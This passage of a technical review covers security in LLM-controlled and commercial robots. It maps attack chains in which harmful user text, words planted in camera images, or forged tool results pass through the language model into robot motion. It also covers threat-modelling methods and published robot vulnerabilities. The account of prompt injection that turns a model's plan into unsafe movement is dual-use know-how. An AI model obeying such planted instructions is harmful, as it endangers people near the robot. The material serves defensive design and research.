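The shortest attack path begins with a malicious user, or someone using a stolen account, who submits a task containing a harmful instruction. If the model follows that instruction over the rules in its prompt, it returns an unsafe plan, and the server dispatches the plan unless something catches it first. The design fault is the lack of any independent check of meaning between the user and the robot. The builder has little control over what users type or how a rented model responds, so adding that check is the practical way to stop the attack.

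In another chain, someone places text or a specially made image where the building's camera will see it. A vision program converts the picture into a written description, which goes into the prompt, and the model follows it as an order. The design fault is that the system turns images into instructions. A deceptive picture could make an older robot's vision software mistake one object for another, but in this system it can replace the whole plan.

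The remaining chain runs through tool calls made inside the model provider's cloud, where the robot's owner cannot see them. Some providers let a model consult outside services while it composes its answer. A compromised service could return a note that site policy has suspended obstacle avoidance in this area. The model would take the note into account, and the server would receive only the finished plan, with no record of the lookup. An owner could turn off the provider's tools and have the server do the lookups instead, which would at least make the crossing visible.

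Any of the three can outlast the original attack. If the harmful text gets into the server's memory of past tasks, the server may include it in later prompts after the attacker has gone. Investigators would also struggle to find the cause, because no component in the modelled system keeps a signed log of the plans, prompts or commands it handles.

All three chains pass through the model's reply and then the wireless link, so every harmful plan would pass through a gate placed between the two. The gate would still need the details of the errand to detect a wrong destination.

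The evidence for the chains is uneven. Nagaraja and colleagues tested nothing on a physical robot and rely on attacks that other researchers have published. For the malicious user, they cite experiments on robots, RoboPAIR and BadRobot. For the camera, they cite work showing that instructions in images can take over a model's output, and for the hidden tool call, they cite indirect prompt injection against software. Each step of the camera and tool-call chains is plausible, but the cited work does not demonstrate either chain from the initial attack through to a robot's movement.

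They also deliberately exclude poisoned training data and the rest of the model's supply chain, groups of robots, attackers who already have privileged access, and attackers with the resources of a state. Of the diagram's 26 data flows, 14 belong to the six crossings. The placement of the boundaries causes another omission, because they assume that everything on the server runs under one administrator and draw the robot as a single process. That process contains the velocity channel, the motor drives and any safety controller, so the diagram would not show an unprotected bus like the one that let the voice service drive the wheels.

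Concentrating on crossings is still reasonable. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid robot security and found that problems repeatedly appeared at the interfaces between layers, such as between sensors and the software that interprets them. Only a few of the studies followed an attack across more than one layer.

### Starting from the command, or from the network

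Analysts using STRIDE start with the parts of a system and look for attackers, while those using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) start with the losses they want to prevent and look for commands that could cause them. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. For example, a robot can have the wrong wheel radius in its settings while every program in it works as written.

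The analyst lists the losses, then the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then draws the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback returns. Each command is checked for four ways it could be unsafe: it isn't given when needed, it is given when dangerous, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. In a small banking example from Benninghoff (2016), one loss is money missing from an account, one hazard is an unintended payment, and the matching constraint is that the system must prevent unintended debits. Benninghoff then analyzes individual commands, such as "credit".

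Young and Leveson, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended STPA to deliberate harm as STPA-Sec. They shift attention from the attacker to the structure that let the system enter a vulnerable state, so the analyst doesn't have to predict every attack. However, while STPA helps an analyst find causes of an unsafe command, it offers little guidance on deliberate causes, which depend on what the attacker wants and can do. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* also criticizes the method for neglecting matters outside safety.

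Threat models for factories and other industrial sites often start from the network. IEC 62443-3-2 (IEC, 2020) requires those responsible for a control system to divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each, set a target security level for each, and document the resulting requirements. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path for communication between zones. Target levels run from 1, for protection against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. According to Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443*, an initial risk assessment defines the zones and a more detailed one sets the target levels, but the standard does not prescribe an assessment method.

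The edge of a zone is a trust boundary, and the conduits are the crossings that the designers permit. However, two machines should not trust each other just because they share a zone. A voice service and a motion controller might need equal protection from outsiders, but the voice service still should not send velocity commands.

### One command, three analyses

To carry out the command "open the ward door", the robot's task software sends a request with the door's name, the requested state and the robot's name. The building's adapter checks the request against a stored list of which robots may use which doors, then releases the lock.

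The request crosses from the robot system to the building, so the analyst checks it for each of the six types of threat in STRIDE. Another device could send a request in the robot's name. Someone could change the door's name in transit, or edit the stored list. If drugs go missing, there may be no record of who opened the door. An eavesdropper could learn when the ward is easiest to enter. A flood of requests could keep the door shut. The adapter might accept door requests from a program that only has permission to call lifts. Most of these threats have familiar remedies, such as signed messages and protected logs.

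In **STPA**, the analyst assumes nothing about attackers and considers when the command itself would be unsafe. If the request to open the door never comes, a robot waits outside with blood that a patient needs. If the request comes while a confused patient is standing behind the door, the patient can walk out, even though the robot is genuine and its message is correctly signed. If it comes 40 seconds early because a bed is blocking the corridor, the door stands open with no robot near it. If the robot stops on the threshold, the door stays open until someone moves the robot. These cases suggest rules that STRIDE would be unlikely to produce, such as opening the door only when the robot is within two metres and sounding an alarm if the door stays open.

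In a zones-and-conduits diagram, the analyst puts the ward doors in one zone, the robots and their server in another, and the visitors' Wi-Fi in a third. A single conduit joins the robots to the doors and carries only door requests. Drawing the diagram could reveal that a visitor's phone can reach the door adapter directly. It could also reveal that the robot supplier's remote maintenance connection, which nobody had associated with the doors, leads into the robot zone and from there through the conduit to the locks.

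The false notice that sends a delivery to the wrong station is harder to catch. If it sends the robot to another ward, the conduit lets the robot's request through because the sender and format are correct. STRIDE finds the problem only if the diagram includes the camera and the analyst treats words in a picture as possible tampering with the planner's input. STPA readily produces "the robot opens a door that its errand does not require", but someone still has to think of the notice as a cause. For a robot that controls doors, it seems sensible to use STPA to find the dangerous commands, STRIDE to find ways an attacker could produce them, and zones to reduce the number of machines that can send them.

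### How much analysts miss

Researchers have measured how well people use STRIDE, mostly by studying students. They compare each team's list of threats with a reference list and count the real threats the team missed and the mistaken ones it added.

Scandariato and colleagues gave a newspaper publisher's online system to 57 final-year master's students over three years. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 students analyse a home monitoring system with sensors and actuators. Some students examined it element by element and others interaction by interaction. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated that comparison with 45 students, nearly all working in pairs.

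| Study and group | Reported threats that were wrong | Real threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years (10 teams) | 19% | 64% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year (4 teams) | 24% | 69% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by element (14 teams) | about 40% | 38% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction (13 teams) | about 40% | 51% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, by element (12 teams) | 60% | not measured |
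| Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction (10 teams) | 57% | not measured |

The share of wrong threats depends partly on how entries were marked. Mbaka and Tuma counted an entry as wrong if it lacked a proper description, and one pair handed in 63 wrong entries and 7 right ones. Missed threats matter more for a robot because they can stay in the product, while a wrong entry takes up some meeting time. Students who worked by interaction did significantly worse on missed threats than those who worked by element. Nagaraja and colleagues also worked by interaction. They are not novices, so the 51% figure doesn't transfer to their study, but the students' results are a reason for a second analyst to go over the same diagram by element.

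Results varied widely between teams in the first two years of the publishing study. One team found 53 real threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer on the task did not tend to find more. On average, teams found 1.8 real threats an hour, excluding write-up time, and they seemed unaware of how many they had missed. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two types with the most omissions, information disclosure and denial of service, and found no particular threat that teams repeatedly missed. This suggests that a simple improvement would be to have two teams work separately and then merge their lists.

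Elevation of privilege was among the threat types that students in both home monitoring experiments reported least. This matters because it is the type closest to unintended authority. Part of the reason is that the standard table assigns elevation of privilege only to processes, while most elements in a typical diagram are flows. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that students also lack a clear idea of how an attacker would achieve it. An analyst working on a robot could compensate by tracing which actuators each process can reach.

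Professionals may do better than students, though the experiments don't show by how much. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues used two industrial case studies to compare STRIDE with a variant that considers risk from the start. People found the same number of threats with both methods in the time available, but twice as many high-priority ones with the variant. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results.

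Even imperfect threat modelling can improve a design. In the third year of the publishing study, four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four neglected authentication, although their instructions told them to cover it. Afterwards, they required stronger passwords, sessions that expire, and a way for customers to tell that they had reached the real system. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion.

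Language models can now do some of the tedious work of threat modeling. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system where several AI agents read a project's code and draft a list of threats and attack steps. The models can invent threats that do not apply, so the system rejects any output that mentions a component it cannot find in the code, and asks a human expert to flag the remaining mistakes. These measures reduce false entries, but they do not help identify threats involving robot components that are absent from the code.

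### Connections missing from the drawing

In all of these experiments, the reference list came from the documented system. They therefore counted missed threats to documented flows, but not failures to notice a cable that was absent from the documents. The measured rates describe how well people read a diagram, and a real robot's diagram also contains errors of its own.

Some of those errors begin as assumptions. In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) examined 96 threat models of one software service and observed that, in practice, analysts leave their assumptions implicit. An analyst who silently assumes that the robot's internal network is unreachable from outside will draw no flow into it. A colleague reading the finished diagram cannot tell whether someone checked for a connection there or never considered one.

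Other connections are unknown to the people drawing the diagram. A purchased module may start a network service that its manual doesn't mention, as inspectors have found in commercial robots. Repairs and updates add more connections. Karachristou and Clark give the example of a camera that engineers install so that a robot can recognise authorised users' faces. The camera is a security measure, but it is also a new entry point. They recommend repeating the analysis whenever engineers add or remove a component.

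STRIDE cannot reveal connections missing from the diagram, because the analyst applies it only to elements already drawn. The same problem arises in STPA when a controller is missing from the control structure, and in a zone plan when a radio is unlisted. To find these omissions, someone has to examine the robot, list its open network ports, running programs and physical connectors, and compare the list with the diagram.

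## Inspections of commercial robots: what is connected to what

People who inspect a commercial robot seldom have its design documents, so they trace the connections in the machine itself. They open the case and identify the chips and connectors, copy the software from storage, list the programs that run at startup, and record what those programs send and receive. Connections found this way exist in a product on sale, unlike those in a threat model, which may exist only on paper. The inspections below cover robot dogs, humanoids and household robots. None of these robots opens hospital doors or calls lifts, so the evidence is about motion and, in one case, cutting power to a motor.

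### Inside a humanoid

Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, sells robot dogs and humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches took apart its G1 humanoid for the security company Alias Robotics and reported the findings in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). The main board is behind the chest cover and has an eight-core processor, storage, a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module, and the circuits that power the motors. The cables attach with ordinary plugs, which makes repairs easy but would also make it easy to insert another device.

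The hardware does not show which program commands which motor, so Mayoral-Vilches examined the software on a running robot. He withholds how he gained access. One supervising program, the master service, starts 22 others: 2 for basic infrastructure, 7 that set the robot up and 13 that do its daily work. In a shorter companion paper in *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) count 26, presumably because they include three test services started by hand and one that Unitree disabled.

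The program that makes the robot walk runs alongside voice chat connected to an internet server, a program that fetches updates, a bridge for remote video and control, and a script runner called bashrunner. The master service accepts requests to start, stop and restart all of these programs. Anything that can send it these requests can therefore stop the walking program, even without permission to control the motors.

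A shared supervisor is a reason to test whether voice chat can move the legs, though it doesn't prove that it can. In 2026 another researcher found a route from the voice-chat program to bashrunner, and from there to full control of the computer that handles walking.

The services exchange unencrypted messages over DDS. The G1 uses ROS 2 Foxy, which came out in June 2020 and which its developers stopped supporting in May 2023. Unitree would therefore have to fix any newly found flaws itself, though the middleware's age does not prove that it has a usable flaw.

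Unitree had put more effort into protecting the robot's settings files, which have two layers of encryption. The outer layer uses one fixed key, the same in every G1, which Mayoral-Vilches recovered from the master service. The inner layer depends on identifiers of the individual robot and withstood more than 500 attempts to break it. The shared key is a weakness because a leak from one robot applies to all of them. However, recovering it removed only one of the two layers from some files and did not let anyone command the robot.

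Mayoral-Vilches rates the G1's security B+ and calls it probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. The robot generates new passwords each time it starts, ties part of its encryption to its own hardware, and blocks attempts to watch the master service as it runs. The praise is somewhat too generous. In comparing the G1 with the rest of the industry, Mayoral-Vilches credits it with having no hardcoded secrets, despite having just recovered one. Much of the protection also keeps the owner out of Unitree's files, and none of the praised features checks whether a movement command came from the right program.

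The study's account of the robot's traffic is also mixed. Every 300 seconds, the G1 sent servers in China a report on its battery, joints, motor temperatures and running services without telling the user. The update program kept a connection open to receive commands as well as software, so Unitree's server belongs on the robot's authority graph. Mayoral-Vilches describes the robot as a surveillance platform transmitting at a steady 1.03 megabits per second. But the 187,378 bytes counted on that connection over ten minutes average about 2.5 kilobits per second, far too little for live video. The robot has the cameras, microphones and software to stream audio and video, but the companion paper acknowledges that its limited inspection did not confirm that the robot does so.

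Alias Robotics also ran an AI agent on the G1 to look for ways into Unitree's cloud. The agent found a private key in a file that every program on the robot could read. The study lists "complete system compromise" as a possible result, but Unitree's server refused a login without credentials, and the team chose not to log in with the key.

### Setting up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth

A new robot needs its owner's Wi-Fi password, so many robots accept one over Bluetooth from a phone. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an exploit that uses this channel to take over Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the robots treated anyone who could encrypt a message correctly as an authorised user. Every robot used the same keys, and Makris had posted them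 online in July.

The set-up software also passed the network name and password from the message, unchecked, to a part of the system that could execute them as commands with root privileges, which give unlimited control of the computer. The flaw affected four models because they share software. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), its entry in the US government's vulnerability catalogue, traces all Unitree firmware to a single codebase.

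Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them, though the demonstration they published only restarts a robot. Makris was also concerned that police in Nottinghamshire had begun testing a Go2, and said the force had ignored attempts to warn it.

Some manufacturers' robots do not check which device is sending them commands. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes inspections of three consumer robots by an AI agent that started with only each product's name and access to the robot. With human guidance, the agent found 38 flaws. The Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton, accepted 177 Bluetooth commands from any device up to 70 metres away, including some that controlled the motors.

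The team could switch off the suction motors on the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, while it was cleaning. Suction holds the robot to the glass, so without it the robot could fall on someone below, and a limit on speed or force would not prevent that. The robot also installed replacement firmware without checking who had made it.

### Messages from anyone on the network

Owners of Unitree's Go2 robot dog can build small programs out of blocks in a phone app and assign them to a button on the handheld controller. Laflamme (2026) reports in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that the service receiving these programs accepted them from any computer on the robot's network. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), a public record of the flaw, attributes it to missing authentication and authorisation on one middleware channel.

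A stranger's program would stay on the robot's disk, even after a restart, and run with root privileges when somebody pressed the assigned button. That person would be authorized to press it and would have no reason to suspect anything, and anyone checking a log of button presses would trace the action to the operator.

Unitree asked the pair to repeat the test on newer firmware. The original attack failed because the new version hid the message channels. The same day, they found another way in through the phone app, which keeps its ready-made blocks in a database. When they altered the database, the robot ran whatever it supplied. Hiding the channels had removed one route to the service that runs programs, but the service still executed any program that reached it.

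The developer edition of the Go2, called EDU, kept its channels open. Unitree told Laflamme that it would probably not close them, because of the nature and requirements of that edition. Laboratories buy developer robots so that their own programs can send them messages, which closed channels would prevent. Middleware permissions could restrict access to only the laboratory's programs, but the laboratory would have to write and maintain those permissions.

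### A genuine login for the wrong robot

In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the G1 EDU, the developer edition of the humanoid. One relied on Unitree's cloud service. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that a nearby device could request from the robot an encrypted copy of its secret key, which only Unitree's cloud could decrypt. This design would be reasonable if the cloud decrypted the key only for the robot's owner, but the service checked only that the request came from a logged-in account, which anyone could open for free.

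The same key protected the robot's Bluetooth link and the set-up of its remote video and control connection. Anyone with the key and within Bluetooth range could reach the Wi-Fi set-up software, where further faults gave root privileges on the computer that controls walking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that this software still passed text from the Wi-Fi settings to a script without proper checks. UniPwn had exploited the same kind of trust in the same part of the robot eleven months earlier.

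The other attack route requires access to the robot's network but doesn't depend on the cloud. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), it combines an unauthenticated message bridge, a key that any program on the robot could read, and the voice-chat service. The voice-chat service was a confused deputy, much like the compiler at Tymshare. It accepts documents for the chatbot to consult, and it saved them wherever the sender's file name pointed, including the folder from which bashrunner takes its scripts. Bashrunner then treated whatever was in that folder as trusted.

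Laflamme says an attacker with this much control could disable collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds. A protection that someone can turn off from the walking computer is not a safety controller. Laflamme's warning that the attack could spread by itself from robot to robot is less well supported, because he tested it on only two robots in one room.

At the December 2025 congress of CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported that they, too, could run their own code with root privileges on Unitree's robots, by using prompt injection against the robots' AI agent. They also reported a cloud flaw that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

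The same confusion between authentication and authorisation has affected household vacuums. A researcher using the name tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and found the digital certificate that identifies it to Amazon's cloud. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) reports that the cloud let a client with this certificate send and receive messages for any Shark vacuum in the same region. Amazon's service had identified the vacuum correctly, but Shark's rules allowed that vacuum to command the others. An authority graph for one Shark vacuum would therefore have had to include all the others in the region.

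*Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. This gave access to the home map, the Wi-Fi password and, on models that have one, the live camera. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that in 24 hours tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region and that about 674,000 devices responded to a probe. Nobody took over that many vacuums, but the second number is a rough guide to how many might have accepted a stranger's commands.

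Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers accepted that vacuum's security token as proof of owning nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Hookii Neomow lawnmowers all used the same login for the company's message server. Starting from one mower, IOActive and Alias Robotics found 267 connected machines and confirmed that they could command any of them.

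### The operator's link

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. An operator steers it from a tablet. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) reports that the robot accepted commands over Wi-Fi or a mobile network without encryption or any check that they came from the tablet. Another computer could imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot.

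The robot's internal router also assigned a network address to any device plugged into its physical ports, and ROS 2 ran without authentication on that network. Someone with brief physical access to the robot could attach a small radio and then monitor its data from a distance.

A later advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), covers a newer version of the operator's app. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, move the robot and trigger its emergency stop. With a modified app, an outsider could join the operator's active session without the operator noticing. An attacker on the network could also disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control.

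In that last case, an operator who relied on the app's emergency stop would lose it along with the steering, because both use the same link. A stop button with its own radio, or a switch operated by someone standing next to the robot, would not depend on that link.

### Who has to make the repair

Some of these flaws were in a company's cloud and others were in the robot or its app, which greatly affected how quickly fixes reached owners. The table shows the status of the fixes in early December 2026.

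| Flaw | Place of the repair | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, four Unitree models | Robot firmware | Unitree said in September 2025 that most fixes were complete and would follow in updates |
| Go2, open message channel | Robot firmware | Closed in the standard edition; likely to stay open in EDU |
| Go2, altered phone database | Robot firmware | Unitree released V1.1.13 in February 2026 |
| G1 EDU, key given to any account | Unitree's cloud | Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026 |
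| G1 EDU, Wi-Fi set-up and voice chat | Robot firmware | Version 1.5.5.0 of September 2026 reportedly blocks the attack; Laflamme has not tested it |
| Shark certificates | Shark's cloud rules | Patched on 20 July 2026 |
| Vision 60, 2025 and 2026 advisories | Robot and operator's app | No solution reported |

The mistake that exposed every Shark vacuum in the region was in the cloud, so a single correction there protected them all, and owners did not have to install anything. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" the flaw (*Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*), and tokay0 also recorded it as patched.

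Unitree's ownership check worked just as quickly, but it could not revoke keys the cloud had already issued. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that anyone who already had a robot's key could still use the route.

A firmware update may not repair a robot that is already compromised. Makris pointed out that an attacker with full control of a Unitree robot could stop it from accepting new firmware without the owner noticing. IEEE Spectrum reports that Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to keep the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off its Bluetooth until a repair arrives. On the authority graph, this removes the arrows from strangers to the robot but leaves its internal faults in place.

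The manufacturers also respond differently to outside researchers. Unitree stopped answering Makris and Finisterre in July 2025, but in November it opened an official channel for reporting flaws. It later paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward for the G1 findings. Hypershell told the team that inspected its exoskeleton that it was not pursuing outside security research.

### Counting flaws and counting robots

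On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives its first counts:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby, all types | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
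| Robot flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 assessed flaws required someone to touch the hardware, which is a reason for builders to check radios, network services and cloud accounts before physical protections.

These figures are shares of published flaws, and the share of robots with such a flaw could be quite different. One robot can account for a dozen records, while a robot model that nobody has inspected has none. Researchers also have good reason to look for flaws that attackers can exploit remotely and without a login, because those are the most serious and earn the largest rewards. The safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen.

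The figure for fixes is the most worrying, since the same database lists confirmed fixes for 90% of flaws in AI software. But "no confirmed fix" includes flaws whose repairs nobody outside the company has checked. The G1's September firmware would be hard to classify. Totals also depend heavily on each database's definition of a robot flaw. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robotic systems by 2020, four times the number of robot records in the new database.

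Another approach is to look for exposed robots directly. In 2018 a team from Brown University reported scanning the public internet for computers running the original version of ROS. They found systems whose sensors and motors anyone could reach and, with permission, moved a robot at a US university. The scan is now dated, and a new one would have to look for different signals because ROS 2 programs find one another in a different way.

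It would also miss most household robots, which sit behind a home router and open the connection to the manufacturer's server themselves. For those robots, the exposed point is the server, and the closest thing to a modern scan is the day tokay0 spent watching serial numbers appear.

### From a flaw to an attack

An inspection is strong evidence that a connection exists. Laflamme's program ran on a real Go2, and tokay0 controlled a second vacuum with the first one's certificate. Inspections are much weaker evidence about which manufacturers are careless. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive humanoid may therefore have no published flaws only because nobody has inspected it. The G1 has a long list of published flaws, but it also has the best security design that Mayoral-Vilches has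 seen in a commercial robot.

Robots from Ghost Robotics, Shark, Hypershell and Hookii have similar faults, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to one company. It also isn't new, since IOActive found unauthenticated network services and unsigned firmware in 2017 when it examined more than a dozen robots from manufacturers including SoftBank and Universal Robots. AI agents reduce the time and expertise an inspection takes, so the sample of inspected robots should gradually grow. Some caution about the tone of Alias Robotics' reports is sensible, because the company develops security tools for robots and the reports recommend AI defences of the kind it builds.

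A flaw that researchers have demonstrated may never have harmed anybody. The GCVE record for the Go2 lists a proof of concept (a working demonstration). For the Vision 60's operator link, GCVE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) includes an October 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, but an intruder who watched through a vacuum's camera might leave nothing for the owner to notice.

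Each inspection also applies to particular software on a particular date. The Go2's open channel disappeared between two versions of its firmware.

Most of these inspections stop at the robot's main computers. An attacker with root privileges on the G1's walking computer can issue any command that it can send. The published findings do not establish whether the motor drives would refuse a dangerous command, or whether a separate device would cut the power. Finding out requires sending such commands to real hardware and measuring what the motors do.

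## Laboratory attacks on buses, controllers and safety checks

Between 2010 and 2017, researchers sent unauthorised commands to the motors and brakes of cars, surgical robots and an industrial arm. In each experiment, they took control of one component and measured what the next one accepted. The machines are now old, but the experiments are still useful because the researchers recorded how the motors and brakes responded, a step that most inspections of commercial robots leave out.

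### A bus that does not identify the sender

A car contains dozens of small computers that control the brakes, engine, door locks and other parts. They exchange messages over a shared cable called the Controller Area Network, or CAN, which Koscher (2015) describes as a broadcast network that all modern cars rely on. A CAN message has a number that identifies its subject, such as engine speed, followed by a few bytes of data and a checksum, a value calculated from the message to detect transmission errors. Every device on the cable receives every message, but nothing in the message shows which device sent it, so the brake computer cannot distinguish a braking message sent by the collision-avoidance system from one sent by the radio. Robots also use CAN, which a 2026 survey by Feng and colleagues lists among the links between a robot's physical parts and its software.

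In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues tested what an attacker could do on this bus. They connected directly to the car's internal network and ran tests both in the laboratory and on the road. They could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did, so every device on the bus effectively had authority over the brakes.

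Critics replied that anyone close enough to plug into a car could simply cut a cable. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) recounts that the same research groups answered in 2011 by getting onto the bus remotely, through the radio's music player, the Bluetooth software and the car's mobile-phone link. Neither of the groups' papers named the car or documented the attacks in detail, so outsiders could not easily repeat the work.

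### From the radio to the brakes

Valasek and Miller attacked an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They had compared the designs of many vehicles and picked one that seemed to present few obstacles to an attack, so the result does not describe a typical car. The Jeep's entertainment unit, which runs the radio and touchscreen, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, one of which carried messages for the engine, brakes and steering.

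The entertainment unit ran a service that accepted commands without a login, and any device on the Sprint mobile network could reach it. The researchers connected from Pittsburgh to a Jeep in St Louis. At this point they controlled only the unit's main processor. It could change the radio or the air conditioning but could not send CAN messages, which a separate gateway chip handled.

The gateway chip was a sensible place for a trust boundary because it could have confined the intruders to the radio. However, the main processor could replace the chip's firmware without a cryptographic signature showing who had written the replacement. After studying the firmware for several weeks, Valasek and Miller installed a version that passed their messages to the buses.

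The car's other computers were harder to attack. The researchers could operate the turn signals and locks with ordinary messages, but to stop the engine or disable the brakes they needed diagnostic messages, which mechanics use for testing. Most of the car's computers ignore these above 5 to 10 miles per hour. Checking the car's speed before acting on a message limited the attack considerably, although Valasek and Miller warn that an attacker who could forge the speed reading might get past the check.

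When the Jeep's brake computer received forged requests to brake along with genuine messages that no braking was needed, it switched off collision braking. A Toyota Prius that the pair had tested earlier followed whichever message came more often. The Jeep's response was safer, but it still let an intruder disable collision braking. The steering had a similar defence, which failed when the researchers stopped the genuine parking computer from sending messages that contradicted the forged ones. They could do this only at low speed.

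Valasek and Miller first reported a flaw to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014. The company released a patch on 16 July 2015. Eight days later Sprint blocked the traffic, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers had estimated from a scan of the network that between 292,000 and 471,000 vehicles were vulnerable, so the recall covered about three times their upper estimate.

According to Valasek and Miller, a patched car no longer accepted incoming network connections, which closed the attacker's way in. They did not study the patch closely, and they report no change in how the brakes identify the sender of a message. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, noted that the cars' safety systems mitigate this type of attack but do not completely prevent it.

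### The link between surgeon and robot

The Raven II is a research robot with two surgical arms, which a person steers from a console. It is not approved for use on patients. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) placed a computer on the network between the console and the robot. They had in mind emergency surgery over public or wireless networks, where an outsider could plausibly gain the same access. Twenty engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard surgical exercise.

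The robot accepted valid packets from any source. Each packet carried a sequence number, and the robot skipped any packet numbered lower than the latest one it had received. This is a reasonable way to handle late packets, but sequence numbers don't identify the sender, so an attacker's packets with higher numbers made the robot ignore the surgeon's.

The researchers also altered or delayed genuine commands on their way to the robot. Small changes in position were the hardest to notice. When commands called for large or fast movements, a limit on motor current slowed the arms, so this safety check worked even though the robot did not verify who sent the commands. The five students who rated these attacks all finished the task, and they adapted within about a second and a half, even when the researchers inverted both arms' movements. Delays did more harm, making the task take five times as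 long on average. One student needed 40 seconds without added delay and 632 seconds with random delays of 300 to 700 milliseconds.

The robot's software triggered an emergency stop, halting both arms, whenever a command would have moved them too fast or into a forbidden position. A single such packet from an unauthorized sender therefore stopped the robot, and repeated packets prevented anyone from restarting it. The movement check worked as intended, but the software did not check who sent the command, so anyone on the network could halt an operation.

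Bonaci and colleagues recommend authenticating every packet. To estimate the overhead, they ran encryption on an intermediate computer and found no noticeable extra processor load and about 3 megabytes of extra memory use. Overhead this small is a weak reason to accept unauthenticated commands, though they expected the robot's video to be harder to protect. Some of the other results are based on very few people. The published times for the delay attack come from three students, and none of the participants was a surgeon.

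### A command changed after the check

Network authentication protects a command only until it reaches the robot's control computer. Bonaci and colleagues considered an attack on that computer less likely, because hospitals would probably monitor physical access to it. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker could already run a program on the control computer with an ordinary user's privileges.

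The Raven's control software turns the surgeon's movement into a torque for each motor. It checks the resulting motor command against fixed limits and sends it over USB to an interface board, which converts it into a signal for the motor. The malicious program changed the command after this check but before it reached the board. The board did not verify the command it received, so the motor carried out a command that the software had not checked.

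The robot also had a separate safety processor, which would apply the brakes if the control software stopped sending it a regular signal. The software would stop the signal if it detected an unsafe command, but it had received only the original, harmless one. Because the safety processor relied on the software it was supposed to check, it would not brake until the arm had moved far enough for the software to detect a problem.

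The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and a few of these jumps broke the robot's cables. Such a movement could tear tissue inside a patient. Small errors had no effect unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds, because the controller kept correcting the arm's position. The researchers ran most of the attacks in simulation and repeated representative ones on the robot.

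Computer scientists call this weakness a gap between time of check and time of use. A little notation shows why moving the check helps. Suppose a command changes form as it passes through the robot:

*c*₀ → *c*₁ → … → *c*ₙ

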